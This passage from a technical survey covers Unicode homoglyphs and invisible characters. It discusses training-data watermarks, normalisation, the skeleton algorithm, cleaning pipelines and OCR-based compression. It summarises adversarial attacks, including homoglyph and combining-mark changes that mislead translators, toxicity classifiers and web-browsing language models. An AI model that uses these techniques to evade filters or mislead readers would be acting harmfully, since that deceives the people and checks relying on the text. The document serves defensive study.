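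If T is the loss for the secret mark, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses for the other marks, the strength of the evidence is

Z = (T − μ) / σ

For example, if T is 3.0, μ is 3.3 and σ is 0.1, then Z is −3. If the model wasn't trained on a mark, the chance of a Z at least as far from zero as −2, in either direction, is about 5 per cent. The formal test doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. It measures the share of random marks with a lower loss than the secret one and reports a detection only if that share is below a limit the publisher set in advance, such as 1 per cent. This limit is also the rate of false accusations.

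Wei and colleagues trained models of 70 million parameters on 100 million tokens of text and averaged their results over five runs. The word-level mark gave stronger evidence than the global one. With 256 marked documents, its evidence was nearly as strong as that from adding the same random 20-character string to every document.

Publishers who use the method independently can weaken one another's marks. Most words have only a few look-alike spellings, so once the training data contains enough marked collections, it includes nearly all of these spellings. By then the model has been trained on the random marks too, and the secret one stands out less. This problem hardly affected random strings.

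The evidence also weakened with more training text and strengthened with larger models. The researchers tested this for look-alikes with up to 12 billion tokens and models of up to 410 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. In their best-known result, a model of 176 billion parameters reliably recognised hashes that had occurred at least 90 times in its training data. Because that result concerns hashes, a publisher can't use it to work out how many documents a look-alike mark would need to appear in.

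The test needs the model's token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. The researchers also did not check whether the mark lasts through later training on human feedback.

### What normalisation does to the mark

If the company restores the ordinary letters before training, the training data won't contain the mark. The secret version should then have about the same loss as the random ones, even though the company used the documents. A negative test result therefore doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on them.

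The usual forms of normalisation are not enough to remove the mark. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much hidden information marks can carry in 40 language varieties, and how much remains after different kinds of cleaning. NFKC normalisation removed 96 per cent of the pairs that Unicode treats as compatibility variants, such as full-width letters, but left 93 per cent of the pairs from different scripts. Wei and colleagues took most of their substitutes from Greek and Cyrillic, so their mark should largely survive NFKC.

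Nemecek and colleagues modelled copying and pasting as NFC plus the removal of zero-width characters, which also left substituted letters in place. Only a combination of steps, including Unicode's table of look-alikes, reduced detection to chance in every language. The researchers looked for marks in the text itself, with the original available for comparison, and did not train any models on the text.

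They also found that the method works better for some writers than others, because Latin letters have many look-alikes while most South and South-East Asian scripts have few. Counting both substitutions and invisible characters, an English text could carry 7.09 hidden bits per character and a Khmer text 2.14.

Even without normalisation, a word-level mark would affect duplicate removal, because it changes so many words that a marked article would share few shingles with an unmarked copy on another site. Both could then stay in the collection, and the model would also learn the article's content from the unmarked copy.

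### Later watermarks

*LexiMark* (2025) compared look-alike marks with its own method, which replaces uncommon words with rarer synonyms. After fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), look-alikes made the training text slightly easier to detect than synonyms did. But look-alikes are easier to remove, because a program can map them back to the original characters.

The comparison also found that fine-tuning on text marked with look-alikes severely damaged the model. Quality was measured as the original Llama model's perplexity on ordinary book excerpts divided by that of the fine-tuned model, so 100 per cent would mean no loss. The result was 94 per cent after fine-tuning on unmarked text, about 80 per cent with synonyms and 0.0005 per cent with look-alikes, a 200,000-fold rise in perplexity. The look-alike figure comes from one model and one set of books, and a publisher's documents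 would normally be a tiny part of a training collection, where they should do much less harm.

Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, used invisible characters instead. They placed one sequence, the cue, in some parts of a document and a second, the reply, in others. To test a model, they gave it text containing the cue and checked whether it wrote the reply. The test needs only the text the model writes, not its probabilities.

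When 40 marked documents made up 4 per cent of the fine-tuning data, the test detected 96.7 per cent of cases without a false alarm. The marks also survived the cleaning steps of six well-known training collections, including CCNet. This is further evidence that standard pipelines leave many unusual characters unchanged, although the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to remove the marks.

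Other methods avoid unusual characters. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) adds invented facts in ordinary prose, and the publisher later asks the model about them. These marks resisted data filtering better than earlier ones. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) reports a mark that could persist through light edits to the text and has a proven limit on false alarms.

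Unicode normalisation does not affect a mark made with a synonym or an invented fact in ordinary letters. But such marks change what people read, so they would be a poor choice for a valve manual. A mark made with look-alike characters leaves the visible instructions unchanged.

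## Unicode normalisation and look-alike tables

Much of the work on detecting look-alike characters began with domain names. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher described the danger of look-alike domain names in "The Homograph Attack" (2002) and demonstrated it by registering a version of microsoft.com with Cyrillic letters.

Methods developed for domain names need some changes before they suit ordinary text. A domain registry can refuse a suspicious name, and the applicant can choose another, but a search system that refused the word "nоt" would delete it from the valve warning.

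### Domain names

The domain name system transmits names in ASCII. Software converts other scripts to ASCII with an encoding called Punycode, so "pаypal" with a Cyrillic first а becomes xn--pypal-4ve. Browsers normally convert the name back before displaying it, but they leave it in Punycode if it looks suspicious, so that users don't mistake it for PayPal.

A site's name looks suspicious if it mixes scripts or closely resembles another site's name. Browsers measure resemblance with a table of look-alike characters. The developers of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, add their own entries. *Add more to confusables list* (Shin, 2018) added the Cyrillic letter з as a look-alike of the digit 3, along with tests for imitation digits.

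Registries can also block look-alikes before anyone uses them. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, publishes rules for top-level names such as .com. ICANN (2025) covers look-alikes within the Latin script and between Latin and other scripts. An earlier edition, *Root Zone LGR for script* (2022), "blocked" nearly all such variants, so registering one name prevented anyone from registering its look-alike. paultendo estimates that only 102 pairs of look-alikes pass all the filters for domain names and resemble each other closely.

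*BEYONDGLYPH*, a poster by Miao, Li and colleagues at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, reports that these defences now stop most single-letter swaps. The team tested five other kinds of deception in 26 browsers, 12 social media apps and 17 language models: unusual punctuation, combinations such as "rn" for m, invisible control characters, right-to-left text and misuse of the Punycode prefix.

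A product failed if it opened the site or retrieved its content without a warning. Every browser failed on letter combinations, and 21 failed on right-to-left names. Nine of the 12 apps failed on at least some names, as did all 13 language models that could retrieve web pages. Miao and colleagues attribute the models' failures to the programs that fetch pages for them, which have no address bar or visual warning. They recommend checking addresses in those programs instead of retraining the models.

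The result for letter combinations is a harsh measure of browsers, because a name containing "rn" may be legitimate. If a browser warned about every such name, people would soon learn to ignore its warnings. The poster also gives no results for individual products, so readers can't tell which defences worked best.

### The four normalisation forms

Unicode has four normalisation forms, called NFD, NFC, NFKD and NFKC. D stands for decomposition, C for composition and K for compatibility.

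| Text | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é as one code point | e + accent | é | e + accent | é |
| e followed by an accent | e + accent | é | e + accent | é |
| ﬁ as one character | ﬁ | ﬁ | f + i | f + i |
| Superscript ² | ² | ² | 2 | 2 |
| Full-width ｏ | ｏ | ｏ | o | o |
| Cyrillic о | о | о | о | о |

The normalisation forms rely on two kinds of equivalence, which Di Cristofaro explains using Unicode's documentation. Canonically equivalent texts, such as the two spellings of é, should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalents, such as ² and 2, have the same abstract meaning but may look or behave differently.

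A program applies a normalisation form by looking up each character in Unicode's database. NFD replaces characters with their canonical decompositions and puts any accents in a standard order. NFC does the same, then recombines letters and accents where it can. NFKD and NFKC also use the compatibility decompositions.

Printers commonly used the long s (ſ) in roman type until the 18th century. FileFormat.Info's *Unicode Character 'LATIN SMALL LETTER LONG S' (U+017F)* gives its decomposition as an ordinary s, so NFKC turns "teſt" into "test". Cyrillic о has no decomposition because Unicode treats it as a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin o, so all four normalisation forms leave it unchanged.

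### The skeleton algorithm

Software needs a different method to detect that "not" and "nоt" look alike. The Unicode Consortium defines one in Unicode Technical Standard 39 (current version 18.0, August 2026). The method converts each text to a "skeleton" and checks whether the skeletons match. It uses the file confusables.txt, which maps characters to standard representatives called prototypes.

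For text that runs only from left to right, the steps are:

1. Convert the text to NFD.
2. Remove characters that Unicode classes as ignorable, such as zero-width spaces and joiners.
3. Replace each character with its prototype. A character with no entry in the table stays the same.
4. Convert the result to NFD again, in case the replacements introduced something that decomposes.

Only the third of the four steps changes "The valve is nоt safe", replacing the Cyrillic о with the Latin o. The resulting skeleton is "The valve is not safe". The ordinary sentence has the same skeleton, so the two count as confusable.

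Text containing Hebrew or Arabic needs extra steps because the order on screen can differ from the order in the file. The algorithm first puts the characters into display order, moves accents back to after their letters and replaces mirrored characters such as < and >. Two texts can therefore be confusable in a left-to-right paragraph but look different in a right-to-left one.

Not all software follows every step. A function in the programming language Rust, reproduced on codebrowser.dev, has no separate step for removing ignorable characters, but the Rust library *intl 0.3.0*, on Docs.rs, does remove them. A "not" containing a zero-width space could therefore match the ordinary word in one program but not the other.

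### Why a skeleton is not a repair

The valve sentence makes the skeleton look like a good replacement for the original text. Other sentences come out worse.

| Original | Skeleton | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| valve 10 | valve lO | The number has become letters |
| must not open | rnust not open | "must" is no longer a word |
| modem | rnodern | Same skeleton as "modern" |
| modern | rnodern | Same skeleton as "modem" |

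The table maps 1 to a small l, 0 to a capital O and m to "rn". The standard's worked example includes the change from 1 to l. An early version of paultendo's post on the table shows bold and other styled zeros becoming a capital O. An ordinary zero also maps to a capital O because the table is transitive, so if X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, X and Z also count as look-alikes. A software user called michaelbutler found that "rn" was the only look-alike listed for m in one library's version of the table.

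paultendo's *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing* places combinations such as "rn" outside the table's scope. That is too strict, because the table can map one character to several, as it does with œ and "oe", though it can't match two sequences that look alike only as a whole. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of the Tamil word "shri", which has two spellings that look identical on some common systems.

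A pipeline that used skeletons as its text would damage the text before compression began. "Must" would become several unfamiliar tokens, and a keyword search for "valve 10" would fail unless the search also converted the query. A summariser might infer that "lO" meant 10, but with less evidence than the original text provided.

Comparing skeletons avoids most of this because both texts undergo the same changes. A duplicate remover could hash the skeletons of two paragraphs and, if the hashes match, keep one paragraph in its original form. It would also merge paragraphs that differ only because one has "modem" where the other has "modern", but such pairs should be rare.

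The Unicode Consortium compares a skeleton to a hash code and says that programs should not display it or use it to normalise names. Converting Russian text to a skeleton would replace some letters with Latin ones and leave others in Cyrillic. Skeletons can also change from one Unicode version to the next. The guidance in Mozilla's copy of ICU, a widely used Unicode library, is to compute them when needed and not to rely on a permanent database of them. NFKC text is safer to store because Unicode guarantees that NFKC results for existing characters won't change.

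### Where NFKC and the table disagree

For some characters, NFKC and confusables.txt give different Latin letters or digits. paultendo found 31 cases in the data for Unicode 16:

| Characters | Number | NFKC, then lower case | confusables.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long s (ſ) | 1 | s | f |
| Styled capital I | 16 | i | l |
| Styled digit 0 | 7 | 0 | o |
| Styled digit 1 | 7 | 1 | l |

He put both results in lower case, so the capital O appears here as o. The table replaces the long s with f because the two look alike. This is useful for detecting deception, but it turns "teſt" into "teft" instead of restoring "test".

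Running NFKC first removes the conflict because it replaces all 31 characters before the program consults the table. If someone later reverses the two steps, the errors return and the software gives no warning.

The list covers only conflicts between Latin letters and digits. Greek has another conflict, involving the lunate sigma (ϲ), a form of s shaped like a c. Confusables.txt maps it to the Latin c, while NFKC turns it into ς, the form used at the end of a word. If an edition prints "wisdom" as "ϲοφία", neither mapping gives the standard "σοφία", and NFKC produces "ςοφία".

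### Checking for mixed scripts

A script check finds the scripts each character can belong to, then keeps those that all the characters share. In "nоt", n and t are Latin and о is Cyrillic, so the characters share no script and the word counts as mixed. Digits, most punctuation and mathematical letters belong to a "common" group that matches any script.

The standard also allows for script combinations that are normal in East Asian writing. For example, Japanese mixes Chinese characters with two sets of syllable signs, so a word that combines them doesn't count as mixed-script.

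| Word | Script check | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|
| nоt (Cyrillic о) | Mixed | not |
| nｏt (full-width ｏ) | Single script | not |
| n𝐨t (bold 𝐨) | Single script | not |
| Circ1e (digit 1) | Single script | Circle |
| ѕсоре (all Cyrillic) | Single script | scope |

The script check finds only the Cyrillic letter in "nоt", and NFKC repairs the full-width and bold letters. Neither identifies "Circ1e" or the all-Cyrillic "ѕсоре". A skeleton comparison finds these two only if the program has a list of words or names to compare them with.

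Context can help identify look-alike words written entirely in another script. The Unicode Consortium considers "circle" normal in circle.com, and its Cyrillic look-alike normal under the Russian domain .рф. A browser might warn the user if the two were swapped. Similarly, an all-Cyrillic word that looks English is more suspicious in an English sentence than in a Russian one.

The standard defines several levels of strictness for names. The "Highly Restrictive" level allows a single script, or Latin combined with Japanese, Korean or certain Chinese writing systems. The "Moderately Restrictive" level also allows Latin with one other widely used script, except Greek or Cyrillic, because these share many letter shapes with Latin. Names such as "Toys-Я-Us" and "Ωmega" are allowed only at a looser level.

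A cleaning program should apply the script check word by word, because ordinary sentences often mix languages.

### A pipeline for text before compression

A program that prepares text for an embedding model or a compressor could combine these methods as follows:

1. Keep an unchanged copy of the original.
2. Apply NFKC to ordinary prose and a milder treatment elsewhere.
3. Remove invisible characters that have no legitimate function where they appear.
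4. Replace a single foreign letter in a word that otherwise uses one script.
5. Flag other suspicious characters without changing them.
6. Give the same cleaned text to every later stage.

The pipeline uses confusables.txt for repair, despite the Unicode Consortium's warning. It limits the risk by changing only foreign letters, and only in words that provide enough evidence, so it never turns an ordinary m into "rn" or a 1 into l. paultendo prefers to reject look-alikes rather than replace them, but he is discussing user names, and a user whose name is rejected can choose another.

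The system needs to keep the original text because every cleaning step can make mistakes. The original also lets it show exact quotations, passwords and file names. Storing the original takes up disk space, and the system must also record which cleaned characters came from which original ones, since cleaning may change the number of characters. For example, NFKC turns the ligature ﬁ into two letters and one Arabic ligature (U+FDFA) into 18 code points.

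### Where to apply NFKC

In ordinary prose, NFKC converts full-width and bold letters to regular ones and splits the ligatures that often appear in text copied from PDF files. "ﬁnance" then matches "finance" in an index. Russian prose changes very little because its ordinary letters have no compatibility decompositions.

NFKC can change the meaning of mathematical text. It replaces ½ with 1, a fraction slash and 2, so "Open the valve 1½ turns" becomes "Open the valve 11⁄2 turns". A later program could read that as eleven halves, or 5½ turns. NFKC also removes the difference between a bold 𝐯 for a vector and a plain v for its length. NFC preserves both ½ and 𝐯, so it is a better choice for formulas.

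A program that can't identify formulas could apply compatibility replacements only to letters inside words. It would repair "n𝐨t" but leave ½, superscripts and a free-standing 𝐯 unchanged. This approach would miss some decorative text, such as single bold letters separated by spaces.

Program code should stay unchanged unless the language specifies a normalisation. A quoted string may contain a full-width letter because the program must match that exact character. Replacing it could change how the code behaves, although the edit might look harmless to a reviewer.

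Correct normalisation can still cause a false alarm in a later script check. Many keyboards produce µ as the "micro sign", which belongs to the Common script. NFKC changes it to the Greek letter μ, so the unit in "5 µm" then mixes Greek and Latin letters. Exempting a list of units such as μm and kΩ from the check prevents this.

### Which invisible characters to remove

English text usually doesn't need zero-width spaces, but Thai and Khmer don't put ordinary spaces between words, so writers can use zero-width spaces to mark where a word ends. A tokeniser or line-breaking program may depend on them.

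The zero-width non-joiner and joiner need rules of their own. The Unicode Consortium describes three contexts in which they make a visible difference:

- A non-joiner may separate two letters that would otherwise connect, as in the Persian word for "a letter" mentioned earlier.
- A non-joiner may stop consonants from merging in scripts such as Malayalam. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without it.
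- A joiner may create a merged form, as in the "Sri" of "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala. Without it, the word has an unacceptable appearance.

In the last two cases, the joining character follows a virama, a sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel. A program can therefore check the neighbouring characters and keep the joiner only where it may be needed. The Consortium expects little loss of speed because these characters are rare.

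The rules still allow some unnecessary characters. Tamil uses a joining character in only one case, so most of the other sequences the rules allow there look the same with or without it. The Consortium wrote these rules for names, and they don't cover emoji.

Di Cristofaro shows why software that removes invisible characters should keep those inside valid emoji sequences. The emoji of a face with spiral eyes consists of a face with crossed-out eyes, a zero-width joiner and a dizzy symbol, so removing the joiner leaves two pictures instead of one. The emoji of a woman with medium skin tone juggling uses five code points, including a joiner and another invisible character that selects the picture style.

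Arabic and Hebrew text sometimes needs simple direction marks around punctuation. The Unicode Consortium's rules for displayed names in email addresses allow three such marks but exclude the stronger direction controls that affect a whole run of text. A cleaning program could follow the same rule for short fields. For a longer passage, it should work out the display order before removing the stronger controls, or the cleaned text may differ from what a person read.

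In code, it is better to flag direction controls than to remove them, because silent removal would destroy the evidence that someone had tried to mislead a reviewer. Boucher showed that direction controls in comments and quoted text could make a human reviewer see a different program from the one the compiler processed. The method, which he calls Trojan Source, affected 12 languages, including C, Java, Python and Rust.

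### Repairing a foreign letter

The repair step could require a word to meet four conditions:

- It has exactly one letter from another script.
- It has at least two other letters, all from the same script.
- The foreign letter has a look-alike in that script.
- The word isn't part of a formula, program code, a web address or a list of known exceptions.

"Nоt" meets all of these conditions. The n and t are Latin, and Cyrillic о has a Latin look-alike, so the program writes "not". Checking the result against a dictionary could provide further evidence, but the program would then fail to repair many names and technical terms.

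When a Russian word contains a stray Latin letter, the program has to work in the opposite direction. If someone types "сок" (juice) with a Latin c, the program can search for a Cyrillic character with the same prototype, since the table maps the Latin c and the Cyrillic с to the same one. Several characters may share a prototype (a Coptic letter also maps to c), so the program needs a list of the letters each language normally uses, such as the one in Unicode's Common Locale Data Repository.

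Greek letters in scientific text cause the most dangerous mistakes. The pressure at the bottom of a column of liquid is ρgh, where ρ (rho) is density, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is height. Greek ρ looks like a Latin p, and the other two letters are Latin, so without the exception for formulas the program would write "pgh". This would look plausible because p usually stands for pressure. A scientific pipeline should leave single Greek letters alone unless a dictionary confirms the repaired word.

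This step also has to come before conversion to lower case. The capital Cyrillic В looks like a Latin B, but its lower-case form is в, which doesn't look like b. If a pipeline converts "Вlock" to lower case first, it gets "вlock" and can no longer use the resemblance to restore "block".

Look-alike characters in source code should be flagged rather than replaced automatically. The source of Swift, Apple's programming language, includes a list of look-alikes. A copy kept by Google's Fuchsia project lists at least eleven for the ordinary hyphen, including the en dash and the mathematical minus sign. A compiler can use such a list to suggest a correction and leave the decision to the programmer.

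### What to flag

A word with two or more foreign letters may be a deliberate disguise, a brand name or a scanning error. There is less evidence for a repair than in "nоt", which has only one foreign letter, especially when the word is evenly split between scripts. Heavily altered pages therefore get many flags but few repairs. They might be better suited to rendering the text as an image and reading it back with optical character recognition.

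A valve code such as "В7", written with a Cyrillic В, has no other letters to show which script the writer intended. It passes the script check because the digit matches any script. The program could flag it if the surrounding text is English or the manual's parts list contains B7 in Latin letters.

Digits need a separate check because Unicode has many sets of them. The Bengali digit four (৪) looks like an ordinary 8. If a manual gives a pressure limit of "৪ bar", an English reader sees 8, while a program that uses the character's numerical value reads 4. Neither NFKC nor the script check would flag the digit. The Unicode Consortium recommends identifying each digit's number system by its zero and checking whether a name mixes systems. The same check could cover a whole document, but it would also flag text that legitimately cites numbers in two scripts.

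The flags should go in a separate record that gives the position, code point and likely reading. A marker inserted in the text would add tokens, and a prompt compressor might delete it. The record also lets a search system index both readings of a doubtful code, although this makes the index larger.

The following settings suit the kinds of text discussed here.

| Text | Normalisation | Invisible characters | Single foreign letters |
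|---|---|---|---|
| English or Russian prose | NFKC | Remove outside emoji | Repair towards the word's main script |
| Greek prose | NFKC, but keep the lunate sigma | Remove outside emoji | Repair, with exceptions for units and symbols |
| Mathematics | NFC | Flag | Flag |
| Program code | None | Flag | Flag |
| Persian, Malayalam or Sinhala | NFKC | Keep joiners in the permitted contexts | Repair if the script has a clear match |

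### The same text at every stage

If a search system cleans its documents but not its queries, a query containing "nоt" will miss pages containing "not". If the embedding model gets the cleaned text but the duplicate remover gets the original, the system may store two copies with identical vectors. Cleaning once, before any of these stages, avoids both problems. Training a classifier can be an exception because a model may learn to handle look-alikes from uncleaned examples, as explained in the section on embeddings.

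The program should also record the version of its rules. The Unicode Consortium may change a character's prototype in a new release, so the same word could be repaired differently after a software update. The operator would then have to clean the stored documents again or accept that old and new ones may not match. For a large search index, recomputing the vectors could take far more computation than the cleaning.

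### Measured benefits and false alarms

The available measurements cover only parts of this pipeline. paultendo's program found 1,402 table entries that map one character to one Latin letter or digit. NFKC handles 766 of these and overrides the 31 that conflict with it, so it covers 57 per cent. The remaining 605, which include common Cyrillic look-alikes, need the table. Each character counts equally in these figures, although a Cyrillic о is far more likely to appear in a document than most of the others. In the earlier tests on models and watermarks, NFKC also helped with full-width letters but left most letters from other scripts unchanged.

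The table has gaps too. *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt* (paultendo) reports 793 possible additions, found by comparing images of characters. Of these, 377 resemble l, i or j, which are mostly a vertical stroke. Many of the characters come from scripts that rarely appear in modern documents, so the gap is probably smaller in practice. The closest match depended on a single font, Geneva.

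paultendo, in *248 cross-script confusable pairs that no standard covers*, gives the Thai and Devanagari zeros as an example of a missing pair. He also writes that both map to the same character in confusables.txt. If so, their skeletons match and the standard does cover the pair, whether or not any software makes the comparison. ICANN has started to publish more specific data, including ICANN's *String Similarity Evaluation Data for the Thai Script* (2026). One of the categories in ICANN's data covers pairs that most users familiar with either script would confuse unless they saw them side by side. That is closer to a reader's experience than a comparison of pixels.

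False alarms are harder to estimate. The Unicode Consortium warns that searching for any possible look-alike in another script will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words, but it gives no rate. Even a low rate can matter when real substitutions are rare. Suppose a collection of a million words contains 20 altered words, and a check finds all of them but also flags one ordinary word in 10,000. The check produces about 100 false alarms, so five out of six flags are wrong, and deleting every flagged word would do more harm than the substitutions.

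## Compressing text as an image

A look-alike table only covers characters that someone has listed. Drawing the text and having a model read the picture requires no list. If a font draws Latin o and Cyrillic о identically, both valve sentences produce the same picture, and a model that receives only the picture can't tell them apart.

Security researchers first proposed converting text into an image to defend against hidden changes. The method has since also been used for compression, because an image of a page can take fewer tokens than its text.

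### Character recognition as a defence

Boucher tested optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from pictures, on Facebook's English-to-French translator. The test reused the altered sentences from the Cambridge experiments, 500 for each kind of hidden change. A program applied any control characters, then drew each sentence in Unifont, a free font that covers most everyday Unicode characters. Tesseract, an open-source OCR engine fine-tuned on that font, turned the pictures back into text for the translator.

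This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. Tesseract misread homoglyphs more often than ordinary letters, so the protection weakened as the number of homoglyphs grew. Unicode's list of look-alikes includes characters that are similar but not identical, which probably explains many of the errors.

Tesseract also misread some ordinary letters, which lowered the BLEU score for unaltered sentences by 6.2 per cent. Boucher considers this a fairly small drawback, since the translator needs no retraining, but warns that the lost accuracy and extra computation may be unacceptable in some applications. His account of the test gives no running time.

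The loss of accuracy affects every text, altered or not. A system that rarely receives look-alikes could lose more than it gains, so it might do better to use OCR only on pages that a script check flags. The test also favoured OCR, because the researchers had searched for changes that would mislead the translator without OCR, not changes that would mislead Tesseract.

### Small marks that mislead visual readers

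In *When Vision Fails* (2023), Boucher, Blessing and colleagues searched for changes that would get past OCR. They used combining marks, code points that add an accent, dot or stroke to the letter before them. A person can see a stray dot under the o of "not" and still read the word.

The researchers added up to five marks to each text, using the same search method as in the earlier Cambridge experiments, and drew the text in Arial Unicode. They tested Microsoft's OCR model TrOCR, both alone and as a first step before two other systems. They also tested a German-to-English translator that takes images as input, and Google's CANINE, which processes code points without a learned vocabulary.

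| System | Measure | No marks | Five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR | Edits separating its output from the input | 0 | 12 |
| TrOCR and Facebook's translator | Translation quality (chrF) | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| TrOCR and IBM's toxicity classifier | Correct labels | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| Translator that reads pictures | Translation quality (chrF) | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| CANINE, answering questions | Overlap with the correct answer (F1) | 67.6 | 5.0 |

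The first row shows 12 edits, and dropping the five marks would account for only five of them, so the marks also made TrOCR misread letters. Two marks were enough to push the toxicity classifier below 50 per cent.

People did much better. In a survey with 194 usable responses, between 93.3 and 97.9 per cent of respondents retyped the marked sentences correctly. When they judged whether sentences were toxic, between 80.4 and 99.5 per cent gave the expected answer. But the study reports no comparison group that read the same sentences without marks, and the toxicity question is a coarse test of reading. For example, the sentence "It did not rain" is harmless whether or not the reader notices "not".

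Boucher and colleagues recommend removing the combining marks from U+0300 to U+036F before drawing the text, and state that this fully prevents the attack. That range holds 112 code points, but they count 256 combining marks in Unicode, so some marks outside the range could still get through if the font draws them. If a program applies NFC normalization before removing marks, an o and a dot below it become the single character ọ, which the removal step doesn't change. Removing marks can also damage text in languages that depend on them, and for those the researchers suggest training the model on marked text instead.

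Someone who controls the picture itself can mislead OCR with even smaller changes. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) slightly changed pictures of words so that Tesseract read them as their opposites, with pairs such as "disabling" and "enabling". *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) tested 100 pictures of four-letter words that Tesseract could read. Changing one pixel made it read a different English word in about half of them. Someone who supplies only text can't normally choose individual pixels, but these results show that a misread word may look normal in the output.

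### DeepSeek-OCR

Optical context compression draws a long text as one or more pictures and encodes them as visual tokens. A visual token is a list of numbers that an encoder computes from part of a picture, so it doesn't come from a fixed vocabulary. The compression ratio is

ratio = (text tokens in the original) / (visual tokens in the picture)

If a page of 1,000 text tokens takes 100 visual tokens, the ratio is 10.

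Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, measured how many visual tokens a model needs to recover a page. For a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, their system works as follows:

1. It cuts the picture into 4,096 squares, each 16 pixels wide.
2. A small encoder processes the squares, mostly in local groups.
3. A compression module reduces the 4,096 tokens to 256.
4. A larger encoder combines information from the whole page.
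5. A language model writes out the text.

The researchers tested 100 English pages at two smaller picture sizes, which take 64 and 100 visual tokens. These are the results for three of the seven page lengths.

| Text tokens on the page | Pages | Precision (ratio) with 64 visual tokens | Precision (ratio) with 100 visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 96.5% (10.5) | 98.5% (6.7) |
| 900–1,000 | 14 | 85.9% (15.1) | 96.8% (9.7) |
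| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 59.1% (19.7) | 87.1% (12.6) |

The paper's summary gives 97 per cent precision at compression ratios below 10 and about 60 per cent at 20. The 60 per cent figure is based on only four pages. Formatting differences counted as errors, so the true precision was somewhat higher.

Long pages become hard to read because the letters shrink. At 1.3 tokens per word and six characters per word, including the space, a page of 1,250 tokens has about 5,800 characters. In a picture 512 pixels wide and high, each character has about 45 pixels, a square less than 7 pixels wide, and margins would make it smaller.

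The system can process more than 200,000 pages a day on one Nvidia A100 processor, or about one page every 0.4 seconds, which is fast enough for large collections. This suggests that reading text from pictures needn't be slow, though the running time for the Tesseract defence is still missing.

High precision may come partly from guessing words the model cannot read. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, corrupted the meaning of sentences and words so that DeepSeek-OCR could not guess from context, and its accuracy fell from about 90 to 20 per cent. Among the 13 other models they tested, traditional OCR systems, which locate and recognise text in separate steps, handled the corrupted text much better. DeepSeek-OCR also failed completely at around 10,000 text tokens, a serious problem for a method meant to handle long texts.

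### Glyph

*Glyph* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that answers questions about a long document directly from pictures of it, without first writing the text out again. In the paper's example, the novel *Jane Eyre* shrinks from about 240,000 text tokens to 80,000 visual tokens and fits into a model with a limit of 128,000 tokens.

On LongBench, a set of tasks such as answering questions about long documents, Glyph scored 50.6 at an average compression ratio of 3.3. Qwen3-8B, a text model of similar size, scored 47.5. The results were less favourable on Ruler, which includes many tests of finding particular details in a long text. There the picture's resolution made a large difference:

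- 72 dots per inch: average ratio 4.0, score 72.2
- 96 dots per inch: average ratio 2.2, score 91.2
- 120 dots per inch: average ratio 1.2, score 94.7

Four text models of similar size scored between 86 and 89, so Glyph outscored them only when it compressed the text about twofold or less. A low-resolution picture may lose a detail as small as a single "not" in a manual.

Cheng and colleagues left out a Ruler task that uses UUIDs, long identifiers made of arbitrary letters and digits, because it was too difficult for models that read pictures. Even the strongest models often put the characters in the wrong order or mistook one for another. Models could misread valve codes and passwords in the same way.

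### What should happen to the valve warning

The main experiments on DeepSeek-OCR and Glyph don't include homoglyphs, and Liang and colleagues corrupted sentences and words rather than swapping look-alike characters. The outcomes below are therefore predictions, which assume a clear image and a font that contains all the characters.

| Spelling | Expected picture | Expected reading |
|---|---|---|
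| not | Ordinary | not |
| nоt (Cyrillic) | Identical, if the font reuses the drawing and spacing | The same as for the ordinary spelling |
| nｏt (full-width) | A wider o, with the rest of the line shifted | Probably not |
| n𝐨t (bold) | A darker o | Probably not |
| not with a zero-width space | Usually identical | The same as for the ordinary spelling |

Replacing a letter with a look-alike should not increase the number of visual tokens, because that number depends on the size of the picture. In the trial with contracts, look-alikes increased the number of input tokens more than fivefold. Both versions of a contract would take the same number of visual tokens if they were turned into pictures of the same size.

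Heavy compression could still destroy the warning. In a blurred picture, "not" differs from "now" by only a few pixels, and a language model might well produce "The valve is now safe" because it is a sensible sentence. But if the text with look-alike characters and the ordinary text produce identical pictures, both are equally likely to be misread, so the substitution has no effect.

Wei and colleagues suggest that an agent could store old parts of a conversation as pictures and shrink them over time, so that old text blurs while recent text stays sharp. They present this as an early idea and plan further tests, including whether a model can still find a single fact in a long text. A safety warning from the start of a session would also blur unless the agent kept it as text.

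Reading text as a picture also discards differences that software may need. In a security log, the impostor account "аdmin", spelled with a Cyrillic а, would look the same as the real "admin". The Russian "сор" and the English "cop" would also look the same, so the model would have to choose between them from context. But a model would probably read a pressure limit of "৪ bar", written with the Bengali digit four, as 8 bar, as an English reader would.

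### Differences between fonts

The Cyrillic о is an easy case, but many characters in Unicode's look-alike table differ from their counterparts by a few pixels, with the exact number depending on the font. A low-resolution image may hide these differences, but it also hides differences between ordinary letters.

The reader and the compressor may also use different fonts. Suppose a manual displays "valve 1" in a typeface with a distinctive 1, and the compressor redraws it in one where 1 and l look nearly the same. The picture is then ambiguous, although the original text contained no look-alikes. If a font lacks a character, software typically draws a placeholder, as Boucher and colleagues explain in *Bad Characters*. "nоt" could then become an n, an empty box and a t.

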